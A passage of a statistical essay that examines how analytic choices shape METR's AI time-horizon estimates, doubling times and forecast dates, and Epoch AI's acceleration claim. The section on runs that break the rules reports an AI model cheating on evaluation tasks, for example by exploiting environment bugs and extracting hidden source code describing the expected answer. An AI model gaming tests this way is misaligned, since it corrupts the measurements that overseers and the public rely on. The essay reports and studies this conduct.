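Barry demonstrated this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially. A developer could therefore lower its strongest model's headline 50% horizon by eliminating that model's careless mistakes.

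To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of related tasks at a time, refitted each curve, and predicted the AI model's results on the missing family. The logistic with a common slope predicted best on both of his error measures. When he pulled each model's slope towards the average, predictions improved as the pull got stronger and were best when all the slopes were equal. Nguyen and Fithian's fits also assumed a common slope. Most of the other logistic versions, the Weibull and the local linear fit were about equally accurate, so the data provide little reason to choose between them.

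The result favours the common slope, though a curve's accuracy across the whole suite is only indirect evidence about where it crosses 50% among the few longest tasks. The result also weakens a popular robustness check, which is to compare the doubling times of the 50% and 80% horizons. With a common slope, every 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must have the same doubling time. Even METR's usual fits, which have separate slopes, derive both horizons from the same two numbers for each AI model. In a note for METR, Kwa points out that better performance on very hard tasks can therefore lower the 80% horizon. He recommends a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks to fit one.

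### The regularisation error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also contained a mistake, which doesn't belong in a grid of defensible choices. The software subtracted a penalty proportional to β², the square of the slope, from the quantity it was maximising. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep a fit from following noise. This one pulled every slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that an AI model did equally well on tasks of any length. Barry saw no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero, but saw some logic in pulling them towards their average.

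The penalty flattened every curve. A strong AI model succeeds at most of the tasks, so flattening its curve moved the 50% point towards longer tasks, which lengthened its horizon. A weak model fails most tasks, so its 50% point moved towards shorter ones. The error therefore widened the gap between old and new AI models and made progress look faster than it was. Correcting it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

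Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty in their 2025 sensitivity analysis and found that the trend hardly changed. The best AI model then had a horizon of under two hours, well inside the range of task lengths. A year later, the strongest models had horizons close to the top of that range, and the strength of the penalty had become important. Analysts who cite an old robustness check should rerun it on current data.

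### Which tasks to include and how long they are

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers may have trained on them. Excluding these tasks changes most AI models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10% in either direction. It cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is 0.74 of a doubling and a larger cut than any of the eleven curves produces.

The five long research-engineering problems, all of them public, account for nearly all of that drop. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at problems that involve optimising something, and he thinks the scores are probably genuine. If so, the private-only figure shows how much a handful of long tasks can change the estimated horizon, but it isn't more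 accurate than the usual figure.

Recorded task lengths are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are likely to be shorter than recorded, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. This would make horizons near the top of the range too long. As a crude check, Barry capped every task at 8 hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

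He also used SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds known amounts of noise to the task lengths, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6 under the usual logistic, the fitted pattern implies that adding as much noise as the task lengths already contain raises the horizon by about 56%. Removing the existing noise should then divide the horizon by 1.56, a cut of 36%.

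| Curve | Noise-corrected horizon, all tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) |
| Logistic with a ceiling | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) |
| Logistic, common slope | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) |

Each percentage compares a corrected horizon with the uncorrected horizon for the same curve and tasks. These estimates are imprecise. When Barry added about as much noise as was already present, the simulated horizons ranged from unchanged to 150% longer, and he can't rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60%. The method failed for the local linear curve because some of the noisy fits never crossed 50%.

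The table is nevertheless the closest thing to a published multiverse analysis of a time horizon, and it shows why combinations of analytic choices matter. Its percentages imply that switching to a common slope cuts the horizon by about 30%, and that the noise correction cuts the usual logistic's horizon by 36%. Multiplying these effects gives an expected horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes with both changes, but the actual result is 7 hours 51 minutes. The two changes seem to remove much of the same distortion, and the four curves agree far more closely after the noise correction.

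### Runs that break the rules

METR has to decide what counts as a success before it fits anything. Some tasks award partial marks, which Kwa and colleagues converted to pass or fail using human scores as the threshold. When they kept the partial marks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They considered that too generous, since averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time. Keeping partial marks probably also exaggerates the trend, because they are more common on long tasks.

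How cheating is scored has a much larger effect. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any other public AI model it had run on the same testing set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An analyst could count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or drop it. Depending on this choice, the horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. That is a difference of 4.6 doublings, and METR regarded none of the values as reliable.

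The range is so wide partly because the suite has too few hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If an AI model gets credit for most of the longest tasks, its success curve falls to 50% only beyond their length, where the horizon depends entirely on the curve's assumed shape. An analyst should probably leave such a horizon out of a trend, or treat it only as a lower bound.

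### What gets through to the doubling time

Changing the latest model's time horizon affects the doubling time more when the trend covers a shorter window. Suppose an alternative curve cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 35% and leaves older AI models' horizons unchanged. GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, came out 1,059 days before Opus 4.6. On a line between the two, the cut lengthens the doubling time from 138 days to 150, or by 9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes, came out 346 days before Opus 4.6, and on a line between those two, the cut lengthens the doubling time from 97 days to 117, or by 21%. This is only an illustration, because the two older horizons date from before METR's March correction. A fit through many releases would also be less sensitive to the last one.

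Over several years, then, the choice of success curve matters little. A LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, argued that the logistic assumption nearly guarantees an exponential trend. In the comments, a METR employee replaced the logistic with a straight line, and another reader used local linear fits. Both still found exponential growth, with wider error bars, and the post's author said he now leaned towards thinking the logistic didn't matter. The employee instead attributed the exponential to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly across the logarithm of length, while AI models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. The spread of tasks is also a choice, but Kwa and colleagues report that their results largely held when they reweighted their suite to other distributions of length.

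Changing the required success rate makes little difference to the long-run trend either. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

The starting date changes the estimated doubling time a lot. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three time windows on both its original task suite and the enlarged one. A doubling time of T days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/T) a year.

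| Fit begins | Original suite, 170 tasks | Growth per year | Enlarged suite, 228 tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 3.6-fold | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 4.6-fold | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 10-fold | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

On the enlarged suite, moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half and raises yearly growth from about 4-fold to 17-fold. Changing the suite within the same window changes the doubling time by at most about a fifth. The near-perfect agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new tasks, and these early points strongly influence the slope of a line that starts in 2019.

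METR's new task suite gives a faster estimate of recent growth because it lowered the horizons of old AI models and raised those of new ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The new suite probably has a slightly different mix of task difficulty. METR switched testing software at the same time, but the software explains little of the change, because three AI models tested on the new tasks with both systems got nearly the same horizons.

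All these doubling times predate the correction of the regularisation error, which had made growth look too fast. Removing a third of a doubling from the end of a window that contains six doublings would lengthen the doubling time by about 6%, far too little to close the gap between the windows. The shorter recent doubling times still may not reflect a real speed-up, because chance has more effect on a window with few releases.

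Kwa and colleagues ran into that problem while designing their study. AI models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, but those from 2024 alone gave about three. They decided that such a short window couldn't support a forecast, and wrote the 66 very short tasks so that they could measure models back to 2019.

### Whose time counts on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 on their own tasks, compared with about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Much or all of this gap may come from how the two benchmarks measure human time. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code, while METR times professionals who are new to the task.

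To compare the issues' time labels with actual working times, Kwa and colleagues had their own professionals attempt six issues. Four were labeled "under 15 minutes", which the researchers had converted to an estimate of 3.9 minutes. These four took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. The other two, from the one-to-four-hour band, averaged 132 minutes, close to the estimate of 120. In this small sample, the labels were much too low for the easy issues and about right for the harder ones.

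Underestimating how long easy SWE-bench Verified issues take humans steepens the trend, because weak AI models solve mostly easy issues and their measured horizons are therefore too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while the later o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. Between the two releases, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified.

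The six timed issues allow a rough conversion from labels to professionals' time. The labels rise from 3.9 to 120 minutes, or 4.9 doublings, while the professionals' time rises from 33 to 132 minutes, or two doublings. One doubling of the professionals' time therefore equals about 2.5 doublings on the labels, which lengthens the SWE-bench doubling time from 70 days to about 173. This overshoots 143 days, and six issues are too few for a precise correction. But the adjustment is large enough to make the fast SWE-bench figure poor evidence of faster AI progress. Putting both benchmarks in one grid would mix two definitions of task length.

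A small test on METR's own code also supports this. Outside professionals took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the difference was larger on issues the maintainers fixed in 5 minutes than on one that took them 20. The comparison covers only four issues, and the professional's solution to the longest was poor.

### Horizons outside software research

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, most of which METR had not built. On science questions, mathematics contests and several kinds of programming, horizons ranged from 50 to a little over 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system, which METR measured with an entirely different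 method, doubled about every 20 months.

These comparisons involve more assumptions than METR's main chart. For many benchmarks, METR had only each AI model's overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope, so it assumed the average slope from its own tasks. In the formula that Mertens and colleagues used, the doubling time is proportional to the slope. If success on a benchmark falls twice as steeply as the analyst assumes, the true doubling time is twice as long. METR could check this on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where it also had separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. The true slope there was much steeper than the assumed one, and the approximate method did make growth look too fast.

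METR also excluded benchmarks on which success barely depended on task length. It removed a benchmark if, for more than half of the AI models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. This rule excluded video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of them correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its horizon at over 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its ability. The exclusion is sensible, but it means that METR's finding that no domain showed clearly slower-than-exponential growth applies only to domains where success depends enough on task length for a horizon to be meaningful.

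### Whether tasks matter more than analysis

Barry concludes that the choice of tasks in the suite matters more than how METR analyses them. The evidence supports him for the horizon of a single AI model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range that comes mostly from resampling the tasks. The eleven curves cover a 1.5-fold range, and even the private-only results with the noise correction, at just over 5 hours, are inside the interval.

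Analytic choices may still bias the growth rate even when the horizons stay inside the interval. Resampling can move a horizon up or down, but it tends to move the horizons of different AI models together, so the trend changes little. Most of Barry's alternatives lower the 50% horizon, and they lower it most for the newest models, which slows the trend.

For the doubling time, by contrast, the start date matters more than the tasks. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 changes the estimate by a factor of 2.2, while resampling tasks moves the 2019-to-2025 estimate between 166 and 240 days, a factor of 1.4. This doesn't contradict Barry's note, which concerns the horizons of individual AI models and doesn't address the choice of window. Tasks matter more only when the comparison extends to other domains, where doubling times range from about 2 months to about 20.

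A multiverse analysis of METR's 228 tasks would cover none of that, because it takes the tasks as given and varies only how they are analyzed. Adding a bootstrap accounts for chance in which tasks were drawn from among similar ones, but every resample still consists of tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software and machine learning. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that such tasks are contrived and that METR's human times come from a small and biased sample of people. An analyst can't resolve these objections by choosing a different curve or window, because they concern the data.

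The gap between test tasks and ordinary work matters more for a doubling time if the gap is growing. If AI models do worse on real work by a constant factor, measured horizons are too long but their growth rate is right. Kwa and colleagues looked for a growing gap by rating their tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Each additional sign lowered success by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and cleaner tasks. This is some evidence that the gap isn't growing, but no task scored above 8, and they thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

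There are also reasons to expect the gap to widen. Kwa, in a note for METR, observes that developers can train AI models on anything a computer can grade, and that METR mostly writes tasks it thinks AI will master within a year or two. Both would favour fast growth on the test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is already widening, because the 80% horizon on real research work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This comparison covers only four months at one company, and the work differs from METR's tasks in many ways, so it can't show why growth was slower. But it is evidence about a kind of task that METR's suite leaves out.

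METR has since been changing its tasks. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments. A broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), followed in November. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. AI models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

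The longer tasks should make it easier to estimate the time horizons of the strongest AI models, but the task lengths are again estimates, so noise will again be a concern. The new tasks also change what is being measured, so a trend that combines horizons from the old and new suites will partly reflect the change of tasks, as it did in January. The analyst can separate the effect of changing tasks from AI progress by running the same grid on each suite, using only AI models tested on both.

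## How far the fitted curve moves forecasts

A doubling time describes past releases. To forecast a date from it, an analyst also has to assume what shape the curve will take after the latest release, and curves that fit the past equally well can give dates years apart.

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line and a slightly upward-bending parabola to two years of time horizons on a log scale. Let d be the largest gap between them within that window, with the line placed to make d as small as possible. The gap grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the window, so it reaches 17d two years after the window ends. If d is a quarter of a doubling, or 19%, nobody could detect it among horizons that scatter by a third of a doubling. But two years after the window ends, the gap is 4.25 doublings, and the parabola's horizon is 19 times the line's.

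It is just as hard to tell from early data whether a trend has a ceiling, because a logistic curve starts out almost exactly exponential. When the logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling and a factor of two at half. Kwa and colleagues used a similar argument for fitting only an exponential. They had 12 frontier AI models, and a two-parameter curve already accounted for at least 96% of the variation, so they expected more complex curves to overfit. That is a good reason to describe the data with an exponential, but it doesn't make the exponential's 2029 forecast more reliable.

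### METR's date for a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose this threshold partly because new employees become productive after about a month. To test how robust the forecast date was, they varied the data in several ways, with 10,000 random perturbations for each row of their chart.

| Row | What changes |
|---|---|
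| Tasks | Which tasks are in the sample |
| Runs | Which attempts at each task count |
| AI models | Which releases the trend runs through |
| Weighting and regularisation | Ten combinations of task weights and penalty strength |
| Baseline noise | Every task length, multiplied by a random factor based on the spread of human times |
| 2024–2025 only | The window, which leaves seven frontier AI models |

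The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the 2024 and 2025 data brought the date forward by about two and a half years, more than the width of that interval. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the earlier date because it was based on only seven AI models.

Varying one source of error at a time misses how they combine. Noise in the task lengths has little effect on a six-year trend, but it could have much more on a two-year trend that depends on the longest tasks. A full grid would combine each of the two windows with every other row. It would also vary the curve, whereas every forecast here used a straight line on a log scale. Kwa and colleagues did warn that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and doubts about how well the tasks represent real work, and that the chart left both out.

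Horizons have since grown faster than the central estimate. The fit's mid-2029 forecast implied a horizon of about 2.6 hours in February 2026, six 207-day doublings earlier, but METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In January 2026, Kwa wrote in a note for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, whereas a seven-month doubling time implies about 2.4-fold growth. The row that Kwa and colleagues trusted least has been the closest so far, although METR has also changed its tasks since then.

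### From 12 hours to one month

A horizon of 167 hours is log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings above the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. The table applies the three doubling times that METR published for its enlarged task suite.

| Fit begins | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days | January 2027 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days | February 2028 |

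The 12-hour level reflects METR's March 2026 correction of its regularisation error, but the rates predate it. Corrected rates would be slower and would make all three dates later, probably by a few weeks. Every date would still fall before mid-2028, the early end of the interval METR published in 2025.

The starting level matters too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is between 5.1 and 1.3 doublings short of a one-month horizon. At 130.8 days per doubling, the forecast date moves from November 2027 to July 2026, a wider range than the three growth rates produce. Kwa and colleagues had emphasised that the growth rate matters more. For the older model o1, eight doublings short of a month, they calculated that halving the horizon would delay the date by 0.6 years and that doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Both calculations are right,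 because an error in the rate accumulates with every remaining doubling, while an error in the level shifts the date by the same amount however far away the threshold is.

All three dates assume a constant rate from now on. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and can no longer grow faster than the rest. If the doubling time had gone from 88.6 days back to 196.5 at the start of July 2026, the horizon would reach a month in late August 2027. A change in January 2027 would barely move the date from the constant-rate forecast, because the horizon would already be close to a month.

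### Four curves for the same releases

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post from 2026, refitted METR's enlarged data with four different curves. In each fit, every task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes people, and every AI model has an ability that rises with release date. The fits differ only in the shape of that rise. A straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, and a quadratic lets the doubling time shrink. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

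| Curve | Fitted numbers | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
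| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The four fits predicted left-out results about equally well, with scores at most about 6 points apart. Yet the straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months on the first threshold and 31 months on the second. The post also tried a curve that makes the horizon infinite at a fixed date. The estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

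Near-equal scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The fits let each AI model's ability depart from the curve. If the score leaves out one result at a time, as such scores usually do, the model's many other results still determine its ability closely, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the score. A harder test would leave out every release from the last six months and measure how well each curve predicts them.

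These dates also can't be compared directly with METR's. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, almost the same as 130.8 days, but it reaches a one-month horizon 15 months later than the worked example does. Counting back from September 2028 gives a December 2025 horizon of 49 minutes if a month means 167 working hours, and 3.5 hours if it means 720 clock hours. METR had just measured a horizon of over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, so the post probably counts clock time. That choice alone would account for about nine months of the difference.

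In a comment on the post, Kwa pointed out that METR has data back to 2019 and guessed that the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. The post's author then merged the old and new data and refitted all four curves. Their scores were even closer than before, at most about 3 points apart, so the refit doesn't support Kwa's guess. The older AI models also introduced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves fit well. The most obvious alternative is a line with a break, which the author thought would look better but didn't test because the computation takes so long.

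Requiring 80% success moves the dates as much as changing the curve. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so an AI model that solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time will do worse on one picked at random. On the straight line, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for average tasks and in October 2030 for random ones. That gap may be too wide. Kwa noted that METR's 80% horizon for what appears to be Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, while the post's was about 110 minutes for average tasks and about 5 minutes for random ones. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the post treats errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

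### A curve with a ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took 15 frontier AI models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted

horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂),

where γ is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at half its ceiling, which it reaches on 6 June 2025. On this account, growth was already slowing when they published in February 2026.

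Ge and colleagues' ceiling curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the ceiling curve for several reasons, most of which they acknowledge. The ceiling curve has three adjustable numbers instead of two, and they tested it on the same data they fitted it to. They also chose its numbers to minimise this error, while METR minimised errors on a log scale. A five-minute miss on GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, is almost nothing in minutes but is seven doublings on a log scale. The result therefore depended mostly on how well each curve fitted the last few AI models.

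Ge and colleagues don't state the curve's ceiling, but their reported error limits how high it can be. An average squared error of 27 over 15 models adds up to about 410, so the curve misses no model by more than 20 minutes. GPT-5, released two months after the curve's steepest point, had a horizon of about 138 minutes on the original tasks. The curve was therefore below 158 minutes at its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. It is at half its ceiling there, so the ceiling is below 5.3 hours.

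METR's enlarged task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 8.2 hours. Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling within days of the paper's publication, with a horizon of 12 hours. Its wide confidence interval includes values below the ceiling, so that result alone wouldn't rule out the curve. But METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 11.3 hours even when cheating counted as failure. The simple ceiling curve now looks wrong, unless METR has badly overestimated the length of its longest tasks.

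Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second curve, which multiplies the ability an AI model gets from its basic training by the gain from training it to reason step by step. Each component follows its own S-curve. In their fit, basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Whether progress continues depends on whether another breakthrough of the same size arrives, which they say can be judged only from knowledge of the field.

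This version is harder to check. Up to July 2026 it makes nearly the same predictions as METR's long-run exponential, which was already too low by February. The two curves diverge after July, at the point where METR's tasks become too short to measure the strongest AI models. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of equally steep, evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially and then plateaus. But in that proof, growth on a log scale slows each time a component passes its steepest point, whereas METR's doubling times have been shorter in more recent windows. The fitted curve can avoid this conflict if its reasoning component is steeper than its basic-ability component, but then the proof no longer applies.

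### One assumption in the AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will be able to take over all the coding at a leading AI company, a milestone called the automated coder. It starts from METR's trend and adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up AI research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last. The "doubling difficulty growth factor" controls the last adjustment. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Kwa, reports that changing this factor can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

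A simplified version shows how one number can do this. Suppose the next doubling takes T days and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

T · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d).

The dates below start from 12 hours in February 2026 with T = 130.8 days. The second threshold is 125 years of work, a figure forecasters have used for the automated coder.

| Each doubling takes | One month (3.8 doublings) | 125 years (14.3 doublings) |
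|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | April 2027 | November 2028 |
| The same time | June 2027 | March 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | August 2027 | July 2036 |

The assumption moves the far threshold by nearly eight years but hardly affects the near one. With d = 0.9, the doublings get so short that the horizon becomes infinite by September 2029. The real model ties the horizon to computing power and algorithmic efficiency instead of calendar time, so its other settings also affect the forecast. With plain exponential growth, different choices for those settings have produced forecasts of 2035, 2042 and 2049 for the automated coder.

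The argument for shrinking doubling times is that an AI able to do everything human experts can would have no maximum task length, so its time horizon must eventually outgrow any exponential. A ten-day job also plausibly needs few skills that a one-day job doesn't. A reader of the forecast objected that even a superintelligent system is finite, so its horizon would be too. The AI Futures Project agreed that exponentials are much more common in general but defended an exception for METR's trend. Even if they are right, the argument implies only that growth must speed up at some point before AI matches experts at every task length, not when the speedup starts or whether each doubling takes 1% or 20% less time than the last.

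Kwa's own forecast avoids the problem by leaving out time horizons. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and directly estimates the share of AI research that AI can automate. The median date for 99% automation is mid-2032. When he changed one parameter at a time, only two mattered much: the rate at which better software gets harder to find, and the gain in efficiency needed to automate more of the work. A high value of the first moves the date to 2034, and the date generally passes 2036 only when both are high. These dates vary less than 2028 to 2049, but partly because of parameter ranges that Kwa describes as educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone can test the forecast on past data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

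### Whether to combine the dates

Averaging the dates from different curves doesn't work if one curve never reaches the threshold. An analyst can instead take a weighted average of each curve's probability of crossing it by a given year. With equal weights on the four LessWrong curves, the combined chance of ever reaching a one-month horizon is about 75%, because the saturating curve almost never gets there and the analyst gave the other three 75% of the weight. Dropping the saturating curve raises the chance to nearly 100%.

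The data help little in choosing the weights. A common formula would turn the 6-point gap between the best and worst of those curves into odds of about 400 to 1, even though the post treats the gap as a tie. Accuracy on new releases already counts heavily against the simple ceiling curve, but it can't yet distinguish a straight line from a gentle upward bend, because the two differ most in future years.

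Pooling makes sense among specifications that share a curve and differ in minor ways, such as how they weight related tasks. Pooling across different curves hides the disagreement that matters most. An equal mix of the straight line and the quadratic puts the median date for a 125-year horizon around the second half of 2031, between the medians the two curves give separately. Someone who must plan around a single probability may still need the mix, but should publish the weights so that readers who reject them can substitute their own.

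The AI Futures Project also separates its model's output from its authors' own views. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Reporting the model's output alongside his own forecast lets readers see how much his judgement changed the result. An earlier version of the model had put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028. The project attributes most of the delay since then to changes in the model, and less of it to new evidence about AI.

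## Testing the claim that progress has accelerated

Forecasters disagree about the shape of the curve partly because they disagree about whether AI progress has already sped up. The best-known evidence of a speedup comes from Epoch AI, which reported that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In a short public summary, Epoch AI gave the rates as about 8 points a year before and about 15 after.

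The headline result comes from a single specification. Epoch AI calculated ECI scores for 149 AI models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record at release. It fitted two straight lines, meeting at a break date, to those 17 scores. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, leaving out both ends of the period, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The fitted score rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

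Epoch AI later changed how it computes the joined lines, after someone pointed out that the original method didn't find the best overall fit. The slopes moved by about 0.1 and the break date by one day, so the result hardly depends on this change. The estimates varied much more when Epoch AI resampled the data and refitted the lines. The 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, so progress may have become anywhere from 30% to 210% faster. The interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

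That interval ends about three weeks before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, although Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with their rise. The mismatch may arise because the fitted curve is two joined lines, which can't jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain, the curve would have to start climbing faster before they appeared. The estimated break date is therefore weak evidence of what caused the acceleration.

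### Searching for a break

Choosing the break date from the data makes an analyst more likely to find a break that isn't there, because they can pick a date that fits a random bend in the data. Suppose an index rises at a constant rate, with 17 evenly spaced releases and independent errors. The chance of a false positive is 5% for a date fixed in advance, but up to 24% for a date chosen from the data, based on a standard bound for the largest of many overlapping tests. The chance stays within that bound even if the analyst tries 5,000 dates, because neighbouring dates give nearly identical fits.

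Epoch AI published the scores, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The bend reduces the squared error by 42% compared with one straight line. If Epoch AI had chosen 8 April 2024 as the break date in advance, this improvement would have a p-value of about 0.007. Allowing for the search for a break date, under the same assumptions as before, raises the p-value to about 0.04, so there is still evidence for a break, but it is much weaker.

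Epoch AI's own comparison used the AIC, which favoured the broken line by odds of 13.5 to 1. The small-sample correction introduced earlier adds 1.8 to the straight line's AIC and 5.5 to the broken line's, which cuts those odds to about 2.2 to 1. Epoch AI also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times and found that the broken line had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples. This percentage is probably too high, because each resample contains only about 11 different records on average and the AIC counts the repeats as new data, which favours the more flexible curve.

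### How the earliest releases determine the ratio

Only six of the 17 records come before the break, and four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022. Few benchmarks from that period are still useful, so these early scores are very uncertain. The 90% interval is 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 144 to 149 for o3, but the fit gives both models the same weight.

Epoch AI states that excluding the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. The acceleration remains without them, but its size does change substantially. Keeping the published scores and the April 2024 break, but starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, gives slopes of 2.7 points a year before the break and 16.2 after it, a ratio of 6.1. The data also no longer determine the break date. Any date between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, almost a year apart, fits equally well, because GPT-4 is the only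 model before the break.

Moving the start of the window back by a few weeks lowers the ratio to 1.5. If the data begin on 1 January 2023, the standard cutoff for the ECI at the time, the first record is LLaMA-65B, a Meta model released 18 days before GPT-4. It scored 109, well below GPT-3.5, and counts as a record only because the window excludes GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 126, so the index appears to jump by 17 points in those 18 days, which raises the slope before the break to 10.6.

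| Analysis | Data | Curve | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
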